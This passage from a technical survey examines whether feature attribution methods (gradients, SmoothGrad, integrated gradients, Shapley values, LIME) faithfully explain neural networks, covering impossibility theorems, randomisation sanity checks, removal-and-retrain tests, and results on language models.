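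Any decrease in complexity, however small, counts as "informative". The positive result in the last row also doesn't cover ReLU networks, whose gradients jump at the creases. Günther and colleagues suggest supplying each gradient with a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within it. The gradient is then informative even if the only other thing known is a limit on steepness. For a ReLU network, the radius could extend no further than the nearest crease, which may be very close.

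### How steep trained networks are

Every ReLU network has a Lipschitz constant, because it has finitely many linear pieces. Finding the smallest valid constant is NP-hard, so *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) bounds it from above and below. The upper bound is the product of the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch its input. The lower bound is the steepest slope found at any training example. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the two bounds differ by about 40 orders of magnitude, so a guarantee based on the upper bound would be useless.

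They argue that the true steepness near real data is close to the lower bound. For a small classifier with two inputs, the lower and upper bounds were 136 and 389, and the steepest slope among a million sampled points was 144. For ResNet18, an image classifier, they blended the 1,000 images where the slope was steepest, and the slopes at the blends were less than twice as steep as those at the original images. This is good evidence about typical inputs but not a guarantee, because such a search can miss a small region where the slope is much steeper. Training doesn't make networks flat either. In one small network, the lower bound grew 63-fold during training.

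Some components have no Lipschitz constant. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves this for standard dot-product attention, which lets each token in a language model take a weighted average over the others. Suppose each token is a single number and all the weights are 1. A token with the value 0 attends to every token equally, and the slope of its output with respect to its own value includes the variance of all the tokens. The slope is 67 for the tokens 0, 10 and −10, and 6,667 for 0, 100 and −100. It grows without limit as the two nonzero tokens move further from 0.

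*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) considers this a minor problem in practice, because real inputs are bounded and attention has a Lipschitz constant on any bounded region. Both points are correct, but the constant may be too large to help. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the bounds grow with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence.

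### Eight methods as local approximations

If no linear function can describe a complicated model everywhere, it matters which region an explanation is meant to describe. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) treats eight attribution methods as ways to find the linear function g that best approximates the model f over a random set of altered inputs. The methods differ only in how they alter the input and how they measure the error.

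| Method | Altered inputs | Error to minimise |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | Gaussian noise, shrinking to zero | Difference in slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | Difference in slopes |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise | Difference in outputs |
| Integrated gradients | Input scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Difference in slopes |
| Gradient times input | Input scaled by a factor approaching 1 | Difference in slopes |
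| LIME | Random features switched off, few more likely than many | Difference in outputs |
| KernelSHAP (estimates Shapley values) | Random features switched off, with Shapley weights | Difference in outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time | Difference in outputs |

SmoothGrad belongs in the table because the errors are squared. The single set of slopes with the smallest average squared distance from many gradients is their mean, which SmoothGrad computes. DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation don't fit the scheme.

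Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the worst error, over all inputs, of the best linear approximation to the model. Then an explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood always has an error of at least d in some other neighbourhood. The explanation is itself a linear approximation, so its worst error is at least d, and the other neighbourhood can be any that contains the input where that error occurs.

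In the running example, with x1 between −1 and 7, the best linear function is off by 0.75 somewhere. The gradient's approximation is exact around (2, 1) but off by 2 at x1 = −1. In essence, the theorem is that a straight line can't fit a bent function everywhere, and the neighbourhood where it fits badly may be one that nobody cares about. Its practical use is to show that it makes no sense to ask for the best explanation before choosing a neighbourhood.

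To choose among methods, they propose a sanity check called model recovery, which requires the explanation of a linear model to return the model's weights. Methods that add noise pass. Integrated gradients, gradient times input and LIME fail because they return each weight multiplied by its feature's value. But this check is biased toward sensitivity, since the scores that fail can be the correct contributions, as in the investment example.

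Their better argument against switching features on and off is that it tests only two values of each feature. The function sin(πx) is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1, so on-off LIME gives x a score of zero at x = 1, although the slope there is about −3.1.

### Complete scores and local questions

Under Han and colleagues' theorem, an explanation can be accurate around the input and fail only elsewhere. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that integrated gradients can fail at the input itself.

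They describe the use of attribution scores as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know how the output depends on one feature while that feature stays within δ of its current value. The user has to choose between two candidate behaviours, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, using only the scores. We can rate a decision rule by its probability of being right when the output rises and its probability of being right when the output falls, each for the least favourable model. For any rule that ignores the scores, these two probabilities add up to 1. For example, flipping a coin gives ½ and ½, and always answering "rises" gives 1 and 0.

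The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any complete and linear method, no decision rule can achieve a total above 1, whichever two behaviours the user wants to tell apart. They assume that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood and that the class of possible models includes simple piecewise-linear functions, as the class of ReLU networks does.

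The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but have the same scores. When a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, completeness and linearity force a feature's score to equal h(x) − h(x′), where h is that feature's function, x is its value and x′ is its baseline value. The user wants to know the shape of h near x, but x′ lies outside that neighbourhood. Whatever shape h has near x, extending it in a straight line from the edge of the neighbourhood to x′ can give h(x′) whatever value keeps the score the same.

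In the running example, suppose we replace min(x1, 1) with a function h(x1) that is free to vary, and keep the term 0.1 x2. We then ask how the output depends on x1 between 1.5 and 2.5. Straight lines connect the values in the table.

| Behaviour near x1 = 2 | h(0) | h(1.5) | h(2) | h(2.5) | Slope at 2 | Integrated gradients score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
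| Rising | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Falling | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 1.0 |

All three models output 1.1 at (2, 1) and 0 at the baseline, so knowing those outputs doesn't help. A limit on steepness doesn't help either, because no slope for x1 is larger than 1 in size. Conversely, setting h(0) to 4 and joining it to h(1.5) = 1 lowers the flat model's score from 1.0 to −3.0 without changing the model near the input.

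A positive score therefore doesn't imply that increasing the feature will increase the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect nearby. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. The example is weaker than it seems, because the theorem concerns features that can take many values, whereas a trial either applies a criterion or drops it. Still, a criterion could have a Shapley value near zero because its effects cancel across different combinations of the other criteria.

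The theorem shows that methods meeting two particular requirements give unreliable scores for one kind of question. Sarpong and Commey describe it more broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Plain gradients aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them. SmoothGrad isn't complete either, but a similar construction shows that its scores are unreliable too. Its noise reaches beyond any fixed neighbourhood, so changing the function outside that neighbourhood can give the average slope any value.

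### Where plain gradients succeed

For small enough changes, the gradient does distinguish a feature that matters from one that doesn't. Bilodeau and colleagues consider two possibilities for a feature that moves by up to δ. Either the output changes by no more than δε/2, or it changes by more than δε at some point. The proof uses only the definition of a slope. If s is the slope for the feature, then for all sufficiently small steps α,

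f(x + α) = f(x) + αs + error, with |error| ≤ αε/4.

If δ is small enough, this holds for every step up to δ. If |s| is at most 3ε/4, no step changes the output by more than δε, which rules out the second possibility. If |s| is greater than 3ε/4, the full step changes the output by more than δε/2, which rules out the first. Comparing |s| with 3ε/4 therefore always gives the right answer. Integrated gradients has no such guarantee, however small the change, because its scores depend on the output at a distant baseline.

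However, the size of a "sufficiently small" step depends on the model. As stated, the proposition uses one δ for a whole class of models, which can't work for a rich class. For any δ, some model is flat up to δ/2 and steep beyond it, and has the same zero gradient as a model that is flat throughout. The proof avoids this problem only by letting δ depend on the model. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, any δ up to ε/(2β) works for every model in the class. This is the same condition that made gradients informative in Günther and colleagues' analysis.

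### Experiments on trained networks

Both theorems concern models that could exist, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the problem also affects networks that people train in practice. They used five tabular datasets (on wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks on each dataset from different random starts and explained 20 test examples per network. For images, they tested a sample of ten pixels.

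They found the right answers by running the networks. For each feature, they made 20 copies of the example and varied only that feature, by up to 10% of its range in either direction. For recourse, meaning which way someone should change a feature to get a better outcome, they checked whether the output was higher on average when the feature went up or when it went down. For spurious features, they checked whether the output varied more than it did for 80% of comparable cases.

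Integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to random guessing in almost every test. Input gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tables were simple enough for the slopes to remain accurate over the tested range. Their LIME, like SmoothGrad, used Gaussian noise instead of the standard LIME software's on-off copies, so it unsurprisingly did well where SmoothGrad did.

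Part of the failure of integrated gradients has a simpler explanation than the theorem. For a linear model, its score for feature i is wi(xi − x′i), which has the opposite sign to the slope wi whenever the feature's value is below the baseline. This is why x2 got a negative score in the running example when the baseline was the average input. The recourse test used the scores unadjusted, and for the tabular data the all-zeros baseline was the average of each column. Many values lie below the average, so many signs would be wrong even for a linear model.

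This also explains why using each feature's minimum as the baseline generally worked better, since no value lies below the minimum. Dividing each score by xi − x′i would fix the signs for linear models, but the three models in the table above would still all get the same number.

The results on images are harder to interpret because changing one pixel barely affects a confident classifier's output. When Bilodeau and colleagues tried ranges smaller than 1%, rounding sometimes left the output unchanged. Some of the "right answers" for single pixels may therefore have been little more than noise. Testing larger patches would be more relevant to how people read attribution maps.

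### How far the worst case reaches

The theorem requires only one pair of models that have the same scores but behave differently, so it doesn't show how often training produces such a pair. Training favours some functions over others, and people often know something about the model in advance. For example, if a bank constrains its model so that the output never falls as income rises, the falling model in the table is impossible, and income can't have a positive score while earning more has a harmful effect.

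Günther and colleagues' results suggest that a model's simplicity strongly affects whether its Shapley values are informative. These scores depend on the model's behaviour over much of the input space, yet they are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. They become informative when the depth is limited. No comparable result establishes whether trained networks are simple in the required sense.

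Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for the functions axⁿ − x at x = 1, with n fixed and a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that a complete and linear score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. For example, x² − x has a slope of 1 at x = 1. If the baseline is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, the function's average output at the baseline is 0.64. Its output at x = 1 is 0, so the score is −0.64, which has the opposite sign to the slope.

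The calculation assumes that the baseline values average zero, but the stated conditions don't require this. With n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.87, which meets those conditions, the sign is wrong only about 1% of the time. The average-case result therefore shows again that the baseline matters, but it is weak evidence that the scores usually mislead.

### Asking the model directly

Someone who can run the model often doesn't need attribution scores to answer questions like these. A bank can run the model once to see whether a particular raise would reverse a decision, as long as it also adjusts anything that changes with income, such as taxes.

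Open-ended questions take more runs. Suppose the user wants to know whether moving a feature by up to δ ever changes the output by ε or more, or has no effect at all. Bilodeau and colleagues propose drawing n values at random from that range, running the model on each, and reporting an effect if the output rises at any of them. (For effects that lower the output, the user can apply the same test to −f.) This never gives a false alarm. They give the chance of detecting a real effect as

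1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

The formula follows from the Lipschitz constant L. If the output rises by ε at some point, it must still be raised at every point less than ε/L away. These points form an interval of length 2ε/L within a range of length δ. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the interval covers 40% of the range, and five runs detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows roughly in proportion to L, so with L = 10, reaching 90% takes 57 runs.

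The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. If p features can all move at once, the fraction becomes (2ε/(Lδ))^p. For ten features and L = 1, the fraction is about 0.0001, so reaching 90% takes about 22,000 runs. With L = 10, it takes about 200 trillion. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case for any procedure that relies only on running the model.

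The formula also underestimates the number of runs needed when the output peaks at the end of the range, because half of the interval then falls outside the range. With ten features, a peak in a corner reduces the fraction by a factor of 2¹⁰, and the 22,000 runs become about 22 million. Evenly spaced values work better than random ones here. With L = 1, three values per feature are enough to detect any effect of this size with certainty. This takes three runs for one feature and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 for ten.

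All of these guarantees require a value for L. For a network like ResNet50, the user would have to choose between a proven bound that makes the computation impractical and a measured steepness that might be too low.

### Checking explanations from outside

People who receive explanations often can't run the model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies whether they could check the explanations by pooling them. For example, a group of job applicants might share their data, the decisions they received and the explanations. Each explanation is a simple rule and a region around the applicant where the rule should match the model's decisions. An auditor would then estimate how many of these rules disagree with the model too often within their regions.

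To check a rule, the auditor needs other applicants who fall within its region. Let λ be the share of all applicants in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, in the worst case, the auditor needs a number of applicants roughly proportional to 1/λ, and that about that many are also enough. If the smallest region contains one applicant in a million, the auditor needs millions of applicants in that worst case.

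Regions can easily be that small when there are many features. In their example, the data lie on three closely spaced concentric spheres, with the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. For a point on the outer sphere, a linear rule either misclassifies at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one point in a billion. They designed the spheres to be difficult, so the exact rate doesn't apply to real data. But they point out that a SmoothGrad map of one photograph would be a poor classifier for almost any other photograph, which suggests that the regions for images are tiny too.

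Auditing is more feasible for tables with few columns. If every region covers 5% of applicants, an estimate with 10% tolerances needs at most on the order of 200,000 applicants, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is too many for a group of volunteers, but a regulator could collect that much data from a large bank. Passing such an audit would still not make the explanations trustworthy, because a rule can match the model's decisions and mislead people about the reasons for them.

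These limits apply to auditors who see only the cases that happen to arise. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model, but leave open what kind. Letting auditors choose inputs would help a great deal. An auditor who can run the model on 1,000 realistic inputs from one explanation's region can estimate the explanation's error rate there to within about three percentage points, however small the region is. But the provider has to state the region first, and saliency maps and LIME explanations normally don't specify one.

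## Tests on trained models: do the scores reflect what the model uses?

The correct attribution scores for a trained network are unknown, so researchers test attribution methods indirectly. Some researchers damage the network and check whether the attribution map changes. Others delete the highest-scoring features and measure the effect on the predictions, and others build a network whose rule they already know. These tests often rank the methods differently, partly because they measure different kinds of importance and partly because each test has flaws.

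### Replacing trained weights with random ones

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using any trained model, yet its output can look a lot like an attribution map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests to catch attribution methods that behave like edge detectors:

- **Random weights**: replace the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back to the first, and compare the maps before and after.
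- **Random labels**: shuffle the training labels, train a second network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compare its maps with those of the properly trained network.

If a method depends on what the network has learned, its maps should change in both tests. If the maps for CT scans stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, they could not be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

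Input gradients and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially in both tests, although the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that SmoothGrad's map turns into a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized, which fits the proofs by Nie and colleagues and by Sixt and colleagues described earlier. Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME.

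For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. With signs, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers of an ImageNet classifier were randomized. With absolute values, the maps stayed similar, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several blocks of layers had been randomized.

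This happens because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are black (0) and the rest white (1), and two networks have unrelated slopes drawn from a normal distribution. Black pixels score zero for both networks. The correlation between the two maps is zero with signs kept, but about 0.58 with absolute values. Someone who looks only at each pixel's brightness will see the same digit in both maps.

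Edges can also appear in the plain gradient of an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and sums the results. The gradient for a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. In a uniform region, the ReLUs are either all on or all off, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes, and so does the gradient.

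### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can decide the result of a sanity check. An MNIST image contains nothing except a digit, so the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight the digit, and both may be right. They designed tasks for which the trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Input gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one, so both methods passed.

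This result doesn't refute the earlier criticism of guided backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld compared a trained network with an entirely random one, on tasks that force the early layers to change during training. Guided backpropagation can reflect those changes and still ignore the later layers, which decide between classes. The evidence also consists of example maps that readers judge by eye. But it does show that the test is easy to pass, and Yona and Greenfeld suspect that it is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

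Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. A common measure of similarity, SSIM, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Identical maps give 1. Two unrelated patches of static have a covariance of zero, which makes the factor close to 0, the best possible result in this test. A method that returned fresh random numbers every time would therefore do extremely well. Plain gradients benefit from this because they are noisy.

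They also argue that randomising a network's upper layers should not completely change a faithful map. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, that surface can't affect the output whatever weights the upper layers have, so it should score zero before and after randomisation. Strongly active units also tend to stay influential. If one unit is ten times as active as another, random weights give the weaker unit the larger effect on the next layer only about 6% of the time. In networks with skip connections, much of the signal bypasses the randomised layer, and ResNet-34's logits before and after randomisation remained clearly correlated.

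As alternative evidence, they blurred the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP did much better than input gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Several of the researchers also developed LRP. Blurring the main object will lower the prediction even if the map would have been the same for any other class, so a method can do well on this test and still have the faults that Sixt and colleagues found.

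Binder and colleagues conclude that the random-weights test should only give a yes or no answer, which seems right. They also report Sundararajan and Taly's reply that integrated gradients passes if the signs of its attributions are kept. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) similarly found that all the methods it tested that don't alter backpropagation respond to random weights. Passing shows that a map depends on the network, but the map can still be wrong about which features the network uses.

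### Deleting the highest-scoring features

Removal tests check more directly whether the scores reflect what the model uses. The tester deletes the features with the highest scores, usually by setting them to a neutral value, and measures how much the output or the accuracy drops. If it drops more than it does when random features are deleted, that counts in favour of the method.

The test is quick, but the altered images are unlike the training data, so the drop may reflect that difference rather than the loss of important features. In 2019, Sara Hooker and others proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to address this. The tester deletes the top-ranked features from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The test images now resemble the data the network was trained on. Many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels to delete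 at random.

Because ROAR retrains the model, though, it tests whether a method finds all the useful information in the data, including information the original model may never have used. Suppose a table lists each applicant's income in both dollars and euros, and the model uses only the dollar column. A perfect explanation would assign all the importance to that column. But if the column is deleted, the retrained model will use euros and be just as accurate, so the perfect explanation would score poorly.

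Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, identify another problem. Deleting the features with the highest scores first leaves those with large negative scores in place, and these can still show the object. For example, a patch of feathers might add 1 to the logit for "kite" but 2 to the logits for other birds. The patch then lowers the predicted probability of "kite" and gets a negative score, although a retrained network can use it to recognise a bird. Explaining the logit instead of the probability would avoid this particular case, but features can still get negative scores for other reasons.

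One proposed test keeps the top features and deletes the rest. It freezes the model's hidden layers and retrains only the final layer, to stay closer to the original model. A second version deletes the features with the largest-magnitude scores first. The result is the area between the two accuracy curves, which should be about zero for a random ranking. A negative value means that the lowest-ranked features were more useful than the highest.

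| Network and images | Input gradients | SmoothGrad | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 26.01 | 39.48 | not tested | 72.48 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.44 | 5.24 | not tested | 20.03 |
| EfficientNet, STL10 | −0.41 | 0.92 | not tested | 21.67 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 2.84 | 9.58 | 13.04 | 21.50 |
| Swin transformer, ImageNet | −5.02 | 14.43 | 2.14 | 3.31 |

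Integrated gradients did best on the first four networks. Cai and colleagues take this as support for their test, because theory had led them to expect integrated gradients to beat SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad to beat input gradients. That reasoning is partly circular, because the test deletes features by setting them to a baseline. Integrated gradients measures contribution relative to a baseline, so it has an advantage over methods that measure sensitivity. The low scores for input gradients show that steep slopes are a poor guide to which pixels to keep, but the slopes may still be correct.

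On the Swin transformer, integrated gradients was barely better than random. Cai and colleagues suggest that the cause is either a long flat stretch on the path from the baseline or effects that cancel. They illustrate cancellation with the function (x1 − x2)² at (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The two inputs are equal along the whole path, so every slope is zero and both scores are zero, even though changing either input alone raises the output. A version that adds noise to the points on the path scored 30.05 on this network, and they credit the noise with revealing such interactions. But noise wouldn't help in their example, because the slopes would still average to zero over independent noise, so the cause of the poor result on Swin remains unclear.

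### When gradients rank the wrong pixels highest

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind most uses of saliency maps, that pixels with larger slopes matter more to the prediction. They compared the two ends of the ranking:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their slopes.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%.
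3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy.
4. Subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's.

They call the difference DiffROAR. It is positive if the top pixels are more useful than the bottom ones, and zero on average for a random ranking. Because the ranking uses absolute values, strongly negative pixels can't survive in the way Cai and colleagues describe.

| Images | Network | Ordinary training |
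|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Two hidden layers | Positive at every k below 100% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | Two hidden layers | No better than random for most k |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | Negative for k below 40% |
| ImageNet-10 (ten broad classes) | ResNet18 | Negative for k below 40% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, a network learned more from the pixels with the smallest slopes than from those with the largest. Adversarially trained networks had positive DiffROAR scores on all four datasets, and training against larger perturbations increased the scores. On SVHN at k = 10%, they scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than ordinary networks.

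These results still depend on retraining, so they show which pixels are informative rather than which ones the original network used. The outline of the deleted region can also reveal the class, since a new network might recognise a shoe from the shape of the hole. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real photographs can't show whether the scores reflect what the network uses without knowledge of the features it uses, so they built a dataset where those features are known.

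#### Feature leakage

Each image in BlockMNIST has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same in every image. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or bottom block. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern left nearly every prediction unchanged, so they were relying on the digit.

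The saliency maps of ordinary networks nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues suspected that the slopes were large at the uninformative block because other images had their digit there, and called this "feature leakage". To test this, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit was always at the top. The saliency maps of ordinary networks trained on this version highlighted only the digit. This is good evidence for their explanation, because the square pattern was just as uninformative in both versions.

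They also prove a version of the result for simpler data. An input consists of d blocks, and one of the first d/2 contains the signal, whose sign gives the label. All the other blocks contain only slight noise. For a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width, they show that a maximum-margin classifier exists whose gradient has the same length in each of the first d/2 blocks and is zero in the rest. The gradient therefore shows where a signal can occur, but not where it occurs in a particular input. Earlier work had shown that training leads to a maximum-margin classifier if it converges. The theorem doesn't establish that training leads to this particular one, but in an experiment with 10,000 hidden units, the trained network's gradients had the predicted pattern.

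In a simple example, an input has ten numbers, all zero except for a single +1 or −1 among the first five. The function x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 classifies every input correctly, and its slope is 1 for each of those five numbers. These slopes are accurate, since putting a signal in an empty position would change the output, but they don't identify which position produced the current output. Gradient times input does, because it gives the empty positions a score of zero. In BlockMNIST the same multiplication would help less, since the square pattern has white pixels too.

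This case also suggests why adversarial training helps. Shah and colleagues trained a network to withstand changes of up to 0.35 in every number. Such changes can lower the sum above by 5 × 0.35 = 1.75, which can turn a sum of +1 negative, so simply adding the numbers no longer works. A robust network could ignore any value between −0.5 and 0.5, because after an attack the signal would still be at least 0.65 in magnitude, while the empty positions could reach only 0.35. Small changes at the empty positions would then not affect the output, so the slopes there would be zero. Shah and colleagues leave open how much this kind of mechanism explains the results on real images.

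### Networks whose rules are known

BlockMNIST controls which part of the image is informative, but not how the trained network uses it. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) describe a stricter test in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*. They arrange several images in a grid and restrict the network's connections so that a given output can depend on only one of them. Any nonzero score in the other cells is therefore an error.

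Input gradients pass this test automatically, because the slope for an input that can't affect the output is zero. So do SmoothGrad, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which all use those slopes. The test rules out one kind of mistake, but it would not have caught feature leakage, where the network can respond to the wrong block.

Hand-built networks allow finer tests. In AttributionLab, Zhang and colleagues set the network's weights themselves, so they know the rule it applies to their artificial images. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) do the same for real molecules, building 14 networks that each detect one chemical motif, a particular arrangement of atoms and bonds. The networks made no mistakes on millions of molecules from a public database. For a molecule that contains the motif, a perfect explanation ranks every atom in the motif above every other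 atom.

Each network had two alternative final steps. One took the maximum over all atoms, and the other combined them into an output capped at 1. Saliency maps and gradient times input failed with the capped output because it saturates. If p measures how strongly a single atom signals the motif, the capped output is min(p, 1), like the first term of the running example, so every slope is zero once the network has found the motif. Both methods did better with the maximum, but if a molecule contained the motif twice, the gradient went to only one copy.

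Integrated gradients gave perfect rankings for 11 of the 14 motifs with the capped output, but for only one with the maximum. Matuszek and colleagues traced its mistakes. In one molecule, it scored a carbon atom outside the motif higher than a nitrogen group inside it. Fading that carbon in from zero, with the rest of the molecule intact, never changes the output. But integrated gradients fades in all the atoms together, and near the point where the network starts to detect the motif, the extra carbon briefly raises the output. The method counts this increase, although no real molecule contains half-faded atoms. For another motif, such errors affected about 15% of the molecules.

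They then built a second network for one of the motifs that makes the same predictions but passes redundant messages between neighbouring atoms. On this network, integrated gradients spread the scores over much of the molecule. They warn against using the benchmark to rank methods, because networks with hand-set weights provide little evidence of how common these failures are in trained ones.

### Tests on language models

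Removal tests are the usual choice for language models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with about eight billion parameters. One test replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens with zeros and tracked the probability of the correct next token. The other kept only the highest-scoring tokens. A good ranking makes the probability fall quickly in the first test and stay high in the second, so the overall score is the second result minus the first, averaged over different numbers of tokens.

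| Ranking | Completing facts | Questions about a passage | Sentiment of film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Input gradients | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention weight | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Their own method | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Gradient times input was no better than random on two of the three tasks, and input gradients were worse than random on two. Integrated gradients was clearly better than random on all three, a more encouraging result than those of Liu and colleagues described earlier. But the test may favor integrated gradients, because it deletes inputs by replacing them with zero embeddings, which the method normally uses as its baseline. Even so, the model's average attention weights, which require no gradients, beat it every time. Jantsch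 and colleagues took both measures from earlier work, but they were comparing their own method with its rivals, so their method's lead deserves some caution.

Zeroing whole tokens produces unnatural inputs, so other researchers use a softer test, where each token survives with a probability equal to its score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that this test favors methods with high average scores. On film reviews, random scores got 0.132 on the measure of how well the surviving text preserves the model's output, and integrated gradients got 0.089, because random scores kept about 80 words and integrated gradients kept only about 18.

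Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of the text. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.01 keep 41% of the tokens on average. Taking square roots gives 0.9 and 0.1, which keep 50% and leave the order unchanged. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and average the results.

After the correction, random scores came last on the same measure for both models Huang and Chan tested. A companion measure, which deletes high-scoring tokens instead, gave less clear results: averaged over five datasets, integrated gradients beat random scores on one model and tied with them on the other. In the detailed curves for one sentiment task, most methods outperformed random scores only when more than about half of the text remained. Huang and Chan used 16 steps for integrated gradients, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend,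 which may have worsened its results.

Input gradients did about as well as integrated gradients in these corrected tests, but Jantsch and colleagues found input gradients close to useless. Both groups used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a claim that one method is more faithful than another on language models means little without the details of the test.

### Do the maps help people?

A map's usefulness to people does not depend only on its accuracy. The husky experiment described at the start was a favourable case, and later studies set harder tasks. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) found in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* that attribution maps could reveal a classifier's reliance on a spurious background, but participants failed to identify defective models from the maps and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

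Flaws are much harder to find when the user doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and others trained models to rely on planted signals and tested whether explanations would reveal them to a user who didn't know what had been planted. The explanations mostly failed to do so, especially when the signal was something like a slight blur of the background, which has no location for a map to highlight. The maps also sometimes suggested that a normal model relied on a spurious signal. Similarly, every method was close to guessing in Bilodeau and colleagues' tests for spurious features on images.

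Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) provide a counterexample in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. Their classifier was meant to catch passages of fiction in which someone gets hurt, and they paid contractors to write passages it would miss. A tool highlighted the words the classifier was most sensitive to and suggested replacements. Contractors needed about 13 minutes per successful passage with the tool and 20 without it. The suggested replacements probably account for some of the time saved. The task also suits gradients unusually well, because the contractors wanted to know which small changes would move the output, and they could check every suggestion immediately by running the classifier.

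## Small changes to the input that change the explanation

The function max(x1, x2) returns the larger of its two inputs. At (1.00, 0.99) the output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0), because only x1 affects the output there. At (0.99, 1.00) the output is still 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1). Changing each input by 0.01 has moved all of the importance from x1 to x2.

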